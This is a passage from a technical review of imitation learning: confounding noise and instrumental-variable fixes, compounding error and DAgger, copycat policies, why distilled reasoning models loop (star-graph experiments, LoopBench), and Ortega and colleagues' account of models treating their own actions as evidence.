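| 2 | −0.16 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 5 | −0.07 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 10 | −0.03 | 0.14 | 7.3 |

All else equal, the data needed for a given precision grows with the square of $\kappa$, so $H=10$ requires about 30 times as much data as $H=1$. Swamy and colleagues simulated a brick sliding on a frozen lake and found that ill-posedness also rose as they made the noise last longer.

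An instrument that is too recent removes only part of the bias. If shocks affect two further actions and the learner uses the state from only one step earlier as the instrument, the estimated slope is −0.34, and about half of the bias remains.

In the extreme case, the wind is constant during each flight and changes only between flights. The craft settles $2u$ from its path, where the pilot's intended correction cancels the wind. The recorded action there is zero, whatever the strength of the wind. A cloned policy therefore learns to make no correction, and the wind carries the craft further away at every step. No earlier state in the flight can serve as an instrument, because the same wind affected all of them. The errors of a person who labels a whole recording with one fixed habit, or of a car whose brakes stick on every journey, may be closer to this case than to the short-lived noise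 that the algorithms require.

### Tests on simulated control tasks

Swamy and colleagues tested the algorithms on LunarLander, a game in which a craft must land safely. They trained an expert by reinforcement learning, then added two noise terms to each of its actions: fresh random noise and the noise from the previous step. Both algorithms came closer than behaviour cloning to the expert's intended actions, especially with little data, and both also predicted better on states from flights without noise.

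The other tests used two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. DoubIL and ResiduIL clearly outperformed cloning on both, and with enough data they nearly matched the expert.

These results support the theory under favourable conditions. The noise had exactly the form that the model assumes, and the researchers knew how long it lasted. The experiments had no condition with the same amount of independent noise, so they don't show how much of cloning's shortfall comes from the correlation. Simulations also can't show how often real flight logs or driving records contain noise of this form.

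*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) extended the approach to a second kind of hidden variable. In its example, an airline's pricing expert takes account of seasonal demand, which the data set omits. Fluctuating operating costs, which the expert doesn't know when setting the profit margin, also affect the final price. A good imitator should infer the season from past records but not copy the effect of the costs.

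Their key assumption is that noise at one step is independent of noise $k$ steps earlier, where $k$ is called the confounding noise horizon. The history up to $k$ steps ago can then serve as the instrument. Their algorithm, DML-IL, first trains a model to predict how a trajectory continues from that point, then trains the policy on the model's continuations instead of the recorded ones. The resulting policy uses past states and actions as well as the current state, so it can infer something about the season.

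Shao and colleagues trained each method on 40 trajectories of 500 steps, in the pricing task and with three simulated robots. DML-IL earned the highest rewards. ResiduIL removed much of the noise's effect but could not infer the season, or its equivalent in the robot tasks. Behaviour cloning earned little more than random actions in the pricing task, and giving it the history did not help. A longer history makes the noise easier to predict, and a policy that acts on this prediction adds to the existing disturbance.

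DML-IL did worse as the horizon grew from 1 to 20 steps. The overall size of the noise stayed constant, so its persistence must account for the decline. At 20 steps in the pricing task, DML-IL performed about as well as ResiduIL, because history that old contains little information about the current season.

In practice, users have to choose the horizon because they generally can't verify it from data. Shao and colleagues tested wrong choices when the true horizon was 10. They scored performance on a scale where 1 matches the expert without noise and 0 matches random actions.

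| Horizon given to DML-IL | HalfCheetah | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

A slight underestimate barely lowered the robot's score, but the score halved between 6 and 5. The pricing score declined more steadily. An overestimate is safe in principle, although it weakens the instrument.

The choice of algorithm also mattered, as two other instrumental regression methods failed to learn good policies for the Ant robot. All these methods assume that the noise is added to the intended action. Shao and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for wind or costs but often wrong in healthcare, where hidden causes tend to interact with treatment in more complicated ways.

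### Compounding error without a hidden cause

A cloned policy can also make long runs of mistakes even when it was trained on perfect demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that a learned policy influences the states it meets later, so its inputs in use differ from those in training (a covariate shift). One mistake may take the policy to a state that the expert never visited, where it hasn't learned what to do. Further mistakes follow, and the worst-case loss grows with the square of the task's length.

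Suppose, as a hypothetical worst case, that a policy has a 1% chance of erring at each step on familiar states, and that its first error leads to a state from which it never recovers, so it errs at every later step. Over 100 steps, it makes about 37 mistakes on average, compared with one if it always recovered at once. These 37 mistakes are strongly correlated in time, although the training data contains no mistakes.

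DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, deals with this problem by asking the expert for help during training. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) sets out the loop:

1. A mixture of the expert and the current policy controls the system.
2. The expert labels the states it reached with the correct actions.
3. The learner adds these labels to all its earlier data and trains a new policy.

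The policy therefore learns what to do in the states that its own mistakes produce. The original DAgger paper, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), demonstrated the method on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. The bound on the policy's total error grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of the square of that length, provided that a single mistake adds only a limited amount of error when the expert takes over afterwards. However, an expert must remain available, and people find it hard to give correct steering commands while the policy is controlling the car.

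The instrumental methods don't solve this problem. They correct what the policy learns about the states in the demonstrations, and their bound still contains $T^2$.

### Copycat policies and the dispute over their cause

Compounding error is especially severe when a policy's input includes its own recent actions. If a driver switches between braking and not braking once every 50 frames, a policy that always repeats the previous action predicts the driver's action correctly 98% of the time, without using any information about the road. When the policy drives by itself, it repeats its own last action and so never starts or stops braking.

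de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a similar case involving a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the light can learn to brake only when the light is on, which confuses an effect of braking with its cause. A policy that can't see the dashboard has to attend to pedestrians, and it drives better.

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of several standard control tasks. Policies trained with the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies trained without it, or never did. In the video game Pong, policies given the previous action predicted the expert's held-out actions better but scored lower in play.

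They also cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game. A policy that was given the car's recent path had a better validation score than one that was not (0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). When driving, it had about twice as many collisions, 6.5 against 3.4, although the counts varied widely. They propose training one policy to work with any subset of the inputs, then using expert answers or rewards from trial runs to find the subset that the expert relies on.

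*Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) reports similar failures in imitation methods given misleading inputs. A method that planned ahead at each decision was much more robust, even though the model it planned with contained the same misleading input.

De Haan and colleagues treat the previous state and action as a confounder. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject this description because the learner can observe everything that influenced the expert, which makes $\mathbb E[a\mid s]$ and $\mathbb E[a\mid do(s)]$ equal. With unlimited data that covers every state, and a policy class that includes the expert's policy, behaviour cloning would recover the expert's policy.

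Spencer and colleagues attribute copycat behaviour to covariate shift. A learner with limited data or an inadequate model can't be accurate everywhere. It relies on a feature that predicts well in the demonstrations. Its few remaining errors fall where they do the most harm, which in the driving example is when the driver changes actions.

They distinguish three levels of difficulty. Cloning is enough if the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. An interactive expert is necessary if it can't and the expert never visits some states the learner will reach. In intermediate cases, the expert visits all the relevant states at least occasionally, and a learner with a simulator can give more weight to the demonstrations that resemble its own situation.

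Spencer and colleagues also tested cloning on common benchmarks with 25 clean demonstrations. It scored 4,605 on HalfCheetah, against the expert's 4,487, and 3,353 on Ant, against the expert's 4,186, though the Ant scores varied a great deal between runs. They also report reasonable results from repeating some of the earlier experiments with better optimisation and different models, which weakens the evidence for a deep causal problem in those tasks. Cloning had difficulty on HalfCheetah and Ant in Swamy and colleagues' experiments, and the contrast suggests that the noise added there was the cause, but the two groups used different simulators, so the comparison is loose.

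Some of the disagreement is about words. Shao and colleagues show that the hazard that made the driver brake can be written as a hidden confounder, since it affects both the braking and the brake light. But they accept that the learner could observe the relevant variables in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. Spencer and colleagues agree that a confounder the learner could not observe would cause poor performance even with unlimited data. Swamy and colleagues accept the criticism of the earlier work and present persistent noise as the case that the criticism does not cover.

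A hidden variable can also lead to copycat behaviour through covariate shift. Swamy gives the example of a car whose sensors miss a stop sign that the human driver saw. The policy could infer from other cars slowing down that it should stop, but it makes mistakes before it has seen enough. If it has learned mainly to copy its last action, it then repeats those early mistakes. Swamy's remedy is to train the policy on the trajectories it produces itself, so that it stops treating its own past actions as if the expert had chosen them.

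### Telling the two explanations apart

Poor driving after good validation scores fits either explanation. So does an improvement after DAgger, because the expert's direct answers contain no wind and also cover the states that the learner reaches by mistake. Other observations are more informative:

| Observation | Persistent hidden noise | Covariate shift alone |
|---|---|---|
| Many more demonstrations and a flexible model | The bias remains | The error shrinks if the expert visits the relevant states |
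| Asking the expert about states in the record | Answers differ from the recorded actions in a pattern that depends on the state | Answers match the recorded actions on average |
| Removing past actions from the inputs | The bias remains, because the noise also reaches the state | Copying usually weakens |
| Comparing cloned and instrumented policies | They differ | They agree, given enough data |

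Asking the expert is the most direct of these, because it measures the difference between what the expert did and what they would choose to do. It also takes far less of the expert's time than DAgger, since a sample of recorded states is enough and nobody has to intervene while the learner is driving.

Where no expert is available, Swamy and colleagues offer the comparison in the last row. They prove that, if both policies are estimated exactly,

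$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(s)-\pi_{\text{instrument}}(s)=\mathbb E[u\mid s].$$

The difference is therefore the average hidden noise in each state. In the linear example it is $-0.25s-(-0.5s)=0.25s$, which grows with the distance from the path. On LunarLander, Swamy and colleagues used the comparison to map the states where the noise had the most influence.

A difference between the two policies is not conclusive in a small data set, because a weak instrument gives an erratic estimate. The policies can also differ when neither can represent the expert's rule, because the two methods then spread the unavoidable error differently across the states. Repeating the comparison with more data and a more flexible policy would help rule out both explanations.

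Agreement between the cloned and instrumented policies can also mislead. When the wind is constant throughout each flight, both policies learn a slope of zero, so comparing them shows no sign of hidden noise even though both are wrong. The pilot's answers would still reveal the noise, because at a distance of $2u$ the pilot would say to steer back by $u$, while the log records no movement.

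## The view that the learner makes its own errors correlated

A policy that drifts into unfamiliar states makes runs of mistakes because it never learned what to do there. Pipis and colleagues instead describe loops that form when a model returns to a decision that its training covered well and makes the same choice as before.

The "temporally correlated errors" in the paper are learning errors. The paper shows that a model can repeat a bad choice even when its training traces contain no errors to copy.

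The paper's first experiments did not mask padding tokens during training. Training software adds these tokens to short sequences so that every sequence in a batch has the same length, and the model is supposed to ignore them, but Pipis and colleagues had not passed the padding token's identifier to the model. They retrained the affected models and issued a corrected edition, whose figures are used here unless otherwise noted. They report that their main conclusions still hold, but some results changed considerably. The fault did not affect their tests of existing language models.

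### The star-graph task

The experiments use an artificial search problem. A start node leads to a root, and five branches, each four nodes long, lead away from it. The node at the end of one branch is the goal. The model receives the start node, the goal and a list of the graph's connections, then writes a walk one node at a time. The node labels are shuffled for every graph, so the model has to read the list and can't memorise a route.

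In the experiment on correlated errors, the training walks search at random. Each walk goes from the start to the root, picks one of the five branches with equal probability, and follows it to the end. If the end is the goal, the walk stops. Otherwise it returns to the start and picks again in the same way from all five branches, including those it has already tried. The search takes five attempts on average.

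Many of these attempts reach dead ends, but they are not data errors, because each choice follows the search rule. The rule is easy to learn, since a model can follow it without working out which branch holds the goal. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2 at every visit to the root.

Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with about 85 million parameters on two million sequences. At five attempts per walk, these sequences contain roughly ten million recorded choices at the root. Chance imbalances in the overall frequencies of those choices would be on the order of 0.0001, far smaller than the model's errors.

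### Small errors that persist

The trained model's probabilities at the root were close to correct, at about 0.2 ± 0.05. At temperature one, errors of this size do little harm, because the model still samples every branch fairly often. They matter much more under greedy decoding, because the true probabilities are tied and the branch the model picks depends entirely on its learning errors.

Under greedy decoding, the model reached the goal on only 44.43% of 4,000 new graphs. Pipis and colleagues also counted the visits to the most visited branch in each walk. This looping count averaged 11.84, although a random search needs only five attempts in total.

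Small errors would not cause loops if they were independent from one visit to the next. The most probable branch would change at random, and greedy decoding would search about as well as sampling does. The top branch would be the same on two consecutive visits 20% of the time. In the trained model, it was the same 80.46% of the time. This figure pools all pairs of consecutive visits, so walks with long loops count for more than walks that succeed quickly, but it is still far above 20%.

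One possible explanation is self-reinforcement, in which the model picks a branch and the presence of that choice in its output makes it more likely to pick the branch again. Pipis and colleagues tested this by looking at the branch with the second-highest probability. Greedy decoding doesn't take that branch, so the model can't be reinforcing a choice it has just made. The second-ranked branch stayed the same across 60.29% of consecutive visits, compared with the 20% expected if the errors were independent. The model therefore has a fairly stable ranking of the branches, beyond the effect of following the top one.

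The test does not rule out every influence of the history. The top branch changes in about a fifth of the pairs, so some second-ranked branches were the model's actual choice at another visit. Better evidence is that the probability of the most visited branch stayed near 0.21 on average over successive visits, whereas self-reinforcement would have raised it. The loops therefore needed very little confidence in the chosen branch.

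Pipis and colleagues describe the persistence as an inductive bias of transformers, meaning a tendency that comes from the learner and not from the data. It probably arises because the model reads the same list of connections each time it visits a node, with only the record of its walk changing, and similar inputs tend to produce similar errors. If so, the bias may not be specific to transformers, and comparing several architectures on the same task would help settle the question.

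The persistence was stronger before the correction, when the reported figures were 98.7% for the top branch and 72.8% for the second. The retrained model changes its ranking more often, but both of its figures are still well above 20%.

### Training walks that favour untried branches

A second version of the experiment made the training walks less likely to repeat themselves. The first choice at the root is still uniform. On later visits, each branch the walk has already tried loses a fixed probability $m$, and the untried branches split the lost probability equally. With $m=0.1$, after one failed attempt the tried branch has a probability of 0.1 and each of the other four has 0.225. After four failed attempts, the remaining branch has a probability of 0.6.

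Pipis and colleagues call $m$ a margin. It changes the training distribution but not the loss function, so the model still learns by ordinary next-token prediction. It therefore differs from methods that add a margin to the training objective, and from repetition penalties, which lower the scores of earlier tokens when a trained model generates text.

With $m=0.1$, the model reached the goal in every test under greedy decoding and never revisited a branch. Its preference for untried branches evidently outweighed its persistent errors. A perfect learner would do the same, because an untried branch always has a higher probability than a tried one.

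The correction matters most for this result. In the earlier edition, the model trained with $m=0.1$ still had the same top branch on 52.5% of consecutive visits, and Pipis and colleagues concluded that some looping survives even when the training walks discourage it. The retrained model does not support that conclusion at this value of $m$. The bias toward repetition now looks easier to overcome than before, at least on a task where the model can easily identify which branches it has tried.

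Pipis and colleagues suggest that a developer who trains one model on another's reasoning could apply this result by favouring traces in which the other model tries something new when it returns to an earlier decision.

### Loops caused by a hard choice

The paper's other mechanism involves larger learning errors. At each node, the training walks move one step toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. At the root, only one branch leads toward the goal, so that branch gets the full 0.7. Identifying it is hard because the model has to trace the connections between the root and the goal before it writes the next node, whereas jumping back only requires copying the start node's label.

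Their Proposition 3.1 gives the best that a learner can do if it can't tell the branches apart. There are $n$ equally common situations, each with its own correct action. The training data shows the correct action with probability $1-p$ and an easy action with probability $p$. The learner must use the same probabilities in every situation: $q_0$ for the easy action and $q_1,\dots,q_n$ for the others. Its average loss is

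$$-p\log q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i.$$

Minimising this, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, gives

$$q_0=p,\qquad q_i=\frac{1-p}{n}.$$

With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, the easy action keeps its probability of 0.3, while each branch gets only 0.14. Under greedy decoding, the learner therefore jumps back to the start every time it reaches the root. At the start node, it can easily learn that moving to the root is more probable, so it alternates between the two nodes indefinitely. A perfect learner would give the correct branch 0.7 and never loop.

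The easy action is more likely than any one of $n$ indistinguishable branches whenever $p>(1-p)/n$. Three branches are enough when $p=0.3$, and ten when $p=0.1$. Training traces that seldom backtrack should therefore cause fewer loops of this type. Pipis and colleagues give this as one reason why ordinary instruction-following models loop less than reasoning models, whose training text contains many restatements and fresh starts.

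Temperature affects the two mechanisms very differently. The table shows how often a model would take its most probable action at the root. The percentages are calculated from the learned probabilities, not measured in experiments. The near-tie column assumes a probability of 0.21 for one branch and 0.1975 for each of the other four.

| Temperature | Near-tie between branches | Easy jump back (0.3) beside five indistinguishable branches (0.14 each) |
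|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 48% |
| 1 | 21% | 30% |

At a temperature of 0.1, a learner given the hard choice stays almost completely stuck. A higher temperature frees it, but its probabilities are still wrong.

Pipis and colleagues measured how much longer the walks become in a variant where the training walks sometimes explore wrong branches. At temperature one, the trained model's walks were 2.74 times as long as a perfect learner's. A calculation from the rules of the walk gives a ratio of about 3.6 for a learner with no memory and exactly the probabilities of Proposition 3.1. The limit on response length, which cuts the longest walks short, may account for some of the difference. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because it reduces the looping without teaching the model which branch to take.

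The correction also changed part of this account. In the earlier edition, the model overestimated the true 0.3 probability of jumping back at about 91% of its visits to the root, which made the loops worse. The retrained model's estimate was close to 0.3. Overestimation still appeared in smaller models and early in training. On an easier graph with shorter branches, the mean probability of jumping back was 0.745 for a model with one layer, 0.472 with two and 0.286 with twelve. These averages give more weight to walks that visit the root often. If every walk counts equally, they are 0.532, 0.356 and 0.286.

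The same three models show that a lack of capacity can make a choice hard. Under greedy decoding, the one-layer model went back from the root to the start about 53 times per walk, and the two-layer model about 10 times. The twelve-layer model did not loop and solved nearly every graph. On the graph with longer branches, even the twelve-layer model could not reliably identify the correct first step, so the obstacle there was the training process rather than the model's size.

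### When a hard choice and a persistent preference combine

The near-tie experiment is limited because its training distribution doesn't favour the correct branch, whereas real teachers usually favour the correct step at least slightly. Pipis and colleagues therefore built a variant with ten branches, in which the training walks choose the correct one half of the time. The other half is divided equally among four of the nine wrong branches, giving each of the four a probability of 0.125.

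A perfect learner would choose the correct branch immediately under greedy decoding. The trained model reached the goal in only 15.0% of tests and visited its most frequent branch 16.89 times on average. The top branch stayed the same across 94.58% of consecutive visits. At temperature one, the model's accuracy rose to 79.8%.

Pipis and colleagues suggest the following explanation. At first, the model can't tell the ten branches apart. After it follows a wrong branch and returns, its own record shows that the walk explores that branch, and the training data gives such a branch a probability of 0.125 on later visits. The other nine branches share the remaining 0.875, about 0.097 each, because the model still can't tell them apart. The branch that just failed is now the most probable single choice, so greedy decoding takes it again.

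In this explanation, the model uses its history, because a failed attempt makes a branch recognisable. The loop still involves no self-reinforcement, because the model has correctly learned how often the training walks return to a failed branch. Its mistake is to spread the correct branch's probability over eight others.

### Looping in open reasoning models

Pipis and colleagues also measured looping in openly available reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. The table gives rates under greedy decoding.

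| Model | Share of responses that loop |
|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |

The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. All the models here except QwQ-32B learned by distillation, which means training on text that a stronger model wrote. The definition of looping is deliberately strict. With a looser threshold of ten repeats of a ten-token sequence, the rate for OpenThinker3-1.5B rises to 84%, but nearly all the extra cases the researchers inspected were harmless, such as a solution that reuses the same algebraic expression.

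Smaller models looped more within each family, and the OpenThinker3 students looped more than their teacher. Tests on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, showed the same pattern. Pipis and colleagues argue that the students must have made errors in learning, since the model that supplied their training text rarely loops. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the teacher's text may still contain wrong or repetitive passages. In the star-graph task, training data with only 0.1% looping traces was enough to make the model increasingly certain of continuing a loop once it had begun.

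Size can't fully explain the gap between teacher and student. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has as many parameters as QwQ-32B but looped about nine times as often. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation either.

Most models also looped more on hard problems than on easy ones, as the account based on hard choices predicts. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then repeated a remark about writing the answer in plain text, and they reached this stage more often when the problem was easy. This kind of loop doesn't involve a difficult reasoning step, so neither mechanism explains it well.

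### A benchmark built to provoke loops

A later study, *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026), disputes the role of model size and distillation in looping. Duan, Pang and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems from tasks that tend to cause loops, such as long division to many decimal places and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They distinguish numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. They found no significant correlation between a model's tendency to loop and either its size or whether it was distilled. They conclude that loops result from how these models generate text rather than from limited capacity.

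Their own results look less clear-cut when the two kinds of loop are separated. All three models in each family below are reasoning models.

| Family and size | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
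| Qwen3, 14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |

Statement loops become rarer as models get larger in both families. In the Qwen3 family, numerical loops become more common, which hides this decline in the total. Statement loops are much closer to what Pipis and colleagues studied, so the two papers disagree less about the effect of size than their conclusions suggest. Six models are too few to establish a general rule, however.

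The evidence on distillation is more mixed. Statement loops occurred in 36.0% of responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 5.8% of those from QwQ-32B, which fits the idea that distilled models loop more. But another distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had fewer statement loops than Qwen3-8B (6.3% against 10.4%), so distillation doesn't always produce a model that loops often.

LoopBench supports Pipis and colleagues on another point. Open models without reasoning training had statement loops in at most 2.9% of responses, compared with 4.3% to 44.9% for the open reasoning models. This would be expected if the easy action comes from training text full of restatements and restarts. Numerical loops were about as common in both groups and occurred even at temperature one. Duan and colleagues link them to calculations that produce long, repetitive strings of digits, which is a different process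 from repeatedly making the same decision.

They also found that ideas begin to repeat before words do. They grouped the sentences of a response by the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Before a statement loop began, the response was already cycling through the same few groups, although the wording still varied. This fits the star-graph picture, in which the model repeats decisions rather than phrases.

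The pattern starts early enough to give a usable but imperfect warning. Depending on the model, a detector based on the activations identified 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average at least 1,300 tokens before the repetition started. It also raised a false alarm on 24% to 34% of normal responses. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues similarly found that a simple linear classifier can detect useless repetition from a reasoning model's activations while the model is writing. Their system then cuts the response short and prompts the model to continue.

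Neither detector identifies the cause of a loop. Duan and colleagues found that once a loop had begun, the model's uncertainty about the next token fell almost to zero. In a near-tie, small learning errors might determine which line of reasoning a model returns to, but they don't explain why it then continues with near-certainty.

### How well the star-graph mechanisms fit real traces

Pipis and colleagues looked for the two mechanisms in real reasoning by examining two solutions in which OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck. In a problem about grouping twelve letters into pairs, the model kept restating how a pair of letters forms a word. In the problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, it kept arriving at the same contradiction. It later left that loop and entered another, repeatedly checking the same few sums.

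They cut off each solution where the model was stuck and had both the student and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from there 50 times. GPT-5 then judged whether each continuation made progress. The table shows how many did.

| Point in the solution | Temperature | Student (of 50) | Teacher (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs | 0.7 | 1 | 34 |
| Letter pairs | 1.0 | 8 | 32 |
| Eight-digit numbers, contradiction | 0.7 | 19 | 50 |
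| Eight-digit numbers, contradiction | 1.0 | 21 | 48 |
| Eight-digit numbers, repeated sums | 0.7 | 10 | 34 |
| Eight-digit numbers, repeated sums | 1.0 | 27 | 42 |

The letter problem fits the hard-choices account well, because the student nearly always takes an easy step that leads nowhere, while the teacher usually finds a productive one.

The contradiction resembles a case of correlated errors because the student restarts and repeats the same mistake, but it differs from the near-tie experiment, where the student's probabilities almost matched those of the process that trained it. In the contradiction loop, the teacher escaped in 48 of 50 attempts at temperature 1.0 and the student in only 21. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 barely helped the student, whereas a near-tie should have little effect at either setting. Pipis and colleagues accept that the gap is large, and they compare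 this loop to the variant with ten branches, where a hard choice and a persistent preference act together.

These traces support the idea that learning errors contribute to loops, but they provide no clear example of a loop caused by small, persistent errors alone. The evidence is also limited to two solutions by one student model, judged by another language model. A closer test would list a model's options each time it returned to the same decision and check whether their ranking stayed the same, as in the star-graph task. This is difficult with free text because the same step can be worded in many ways, and Pipis and colleagues did not try to assign a probability to every option.

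When the teacher continued from the repeated sums under greedy decoding, it got stuck in the same loop as the student in all five attempts, although it had escaped in all five when it started from the earlier contradiction. The later starting point came after several rounds of the student's mistakes, and Pipis and colleagues suggest that this confused history may have led the teacher to loop.

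## The view that a sequence model reads past errors as evidence of more

According to the fourth account, a confused history, like the one QwQ-32B continued, might lead a model into further mistakes because mistakes in recorded trajectories are often followed by more. A model that predicts such data well therefore assigns a higher probability to a mistake when the history already contains some.

On this view, confident wrong behaviour can arise without a hidden disturbance like the wind, unfamiliar states or a learning error. States that follow a mistake are familiar because the training data includes many histories that contain mistakes. The model has correctly learned that mistakes in a history make further mistakes more likely, so when its own output becomes the history, one mistake makes it more likely to produce another.

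### Two sources with different error rates

In an invented example, nine in ten training trajectories come from a careful source that errs at 2% of steps, and one in ten comes from a careless source that errs at 82%. The source stays the same throughout a trajectory, its errors are independent of one another, and nothing in the data names it. The marginal error rate is

$$0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.82=0.10,$$

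the same as in the scattered and clustered sets.

Errors are still correlated in the data set as a whole, because each one is evidence about which source produced the trajectory. If a history contains $e$ wrong steps and $c$ right ones, Bayes' rule gives the probability $w$ that the source is careless:

$$w=\frac{0.1\,(0.82)^e(0.18)^c}{0.1\,(0.82)^e(0.18)^c+0.9\,(0.02)^e(0.98)^c}.$$

The next step is then wrong with probability $0.82w+0.02(1-w)$.

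After an error at the first step, $w$ is 0.082/0.100 = 0.82, and the probability of another error is 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.02, or about 68%. It rises to about 82% after errors at the first two steps. If errors were independent with the same marginal rate, the probability would stay at 10% after any history.

| History so far | Probability that the source is careless | Probability that the next step is wrong |
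|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One right | 2% | 3.6% |
| One wrong | 82% | 68% |
| Two wrong | 99.5% | 82% |
| One right, one wrong | 46% | 38% |
| Two right, one wrong | 13% | 13% |
| Nine right, one wrong | close to 0% | 2% |

A learner that sees the whole history and fits the data perfectly gives exactly the probabilities in the last column.

Greedy decoding never makes the first mistake here, because the right action starts with a probability of 90%, which rises with every right step. The first mistake has to come from somewhere else, such as a gust of wind, a learning error or a user who edits the record. If it happens at the first step, the wrong action has a probability of 68% at the second step, so greedy decoding chooses it. That second error raises the probability to 82%, and the policy errs at every step from then on. It does worse than the careless source, which was right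 18% of the time.

The effect of a slip depends heavily on when it happens. After nine right steps, a single error looks like a rare lapse by the careful source, and greedy decoding returns to the right action. It would take five wrong steps in a row to make the policy stay wrong. This protection depends on the source never changing. If an annotator can tire halfway through a recording, the early steps are weaker evidence about the later ones, and a late slip is more likely to lead to further errors.

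### Why a model's own actions are not evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) argues that acting on such predictions is a mistake about cause and effect. A wrong step in the record is evidence about the source because the source produced it, but a step produced by the model carries no information about any source.

The simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The training data shows an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the correct box. A model that isn't given this information can only choose at random. But once it has chosen, it predicts the prize with certainty instead of the correct probability of one half, because the chosen box always held the prize in the data.

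Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the observation that follows. The ordinary update multiplies three terms:

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

If the model chose the action itself, without knowing $\theta$, the action counts as an intervention and its own term disappears:

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

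The model can still learn from the consequences of its action, through the last term, but it learns nothing from having taken it.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with a gambling problem. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25% each. The expert in the data knows which machine is best, but the imitator does not. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The paper shows three runs of 20 rounds for each kind of update. With the action term included, two of the three runs settled on the wrong machine. In one of these, the policy chose the same machine 19 times, although it paid out only five times. All three runs without the action term came to favour the best machine.

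Six runs are only an illustration, but the settings explain why losing didn't stop the repeated choices. Choosing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best one, relative to any particular rival, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A failure to pay multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. A losing choice therefore still doubles the odds that the chosen machine is the best one.

In the two-source example, $\theta$ is the source and there are no observations, so the action term alone raised the probability of a careless source from 10% to 82%. Without that term, the probabilities of a careless source and of a further error both stay at 10% whatever the model has done, and greedy decoding returns to the right action immediately after an error. The term still belongs in the update if an unknown source wrote the first step, because 68% is then the correct probability that the source will make another error.

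Dropping the action term changes how errors are grouped but not their average rate, which is 10% of steps for a policy that samples at temperature one. With the action term, the policy reproduces the clustering in the data, and about 74% of ten-step runs contain no errors. Without it, the errors are independent, and only 35% of runs are error-free. If a single error ruins the task, the policy that treats its own actions as evidence is therefore better under sampling. It does worse when an error occurs early and decoding is greedy or nearly greedy.

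### Factual and counterfactual error signals

A network trained on recorded trajectories learns the ordinary update, since every action in the record came from a real source. Ortega and colleagues describe a training procedure that teaches the other one:

1. The trainer draws a hidden fact at random and shows it to the expert but not to the learner.
2. The learner predicts what the expert would do, then samples its own action from that prediction. This action goes into the history.
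3. The expert reveals the action it would have taken at that point, and the loss penalises the learner for having given that action a low probability. This is the counterfactual signal, because the expert's action never takes effect.
4. The environment responds to the learner's action, and the loss penalises a poor prediction of the response. This is the factual signal, because the response really happened.

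In the two-source example, the trainer draws the source before the learner does anything, so the learner's slips can't influence the draw. The source is careful nine times in ten. After a slip, it still recommends a wrong action only 10% of the time, and the learner's probability of a wrong action converges to 10%.

The procedure resembles DAgger, in which the expert also labels situations the learner has reached, but Ortega and colleagues point out that the two procedures are used for different reasons. DAgger offers little benefit if the learner already predicts the expert's actions perfectly, but the delusion remains even then, however large the model and the data set.

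Recorded demonstrations alone can't supply the counterfactual signal. If the learner samples a different action from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that begins with the learner's action doesn't help, because the hidden fact may be different there. Ortega and colleagues described this as an open problem whose solution would require assumptions about what the hidden facts might be.

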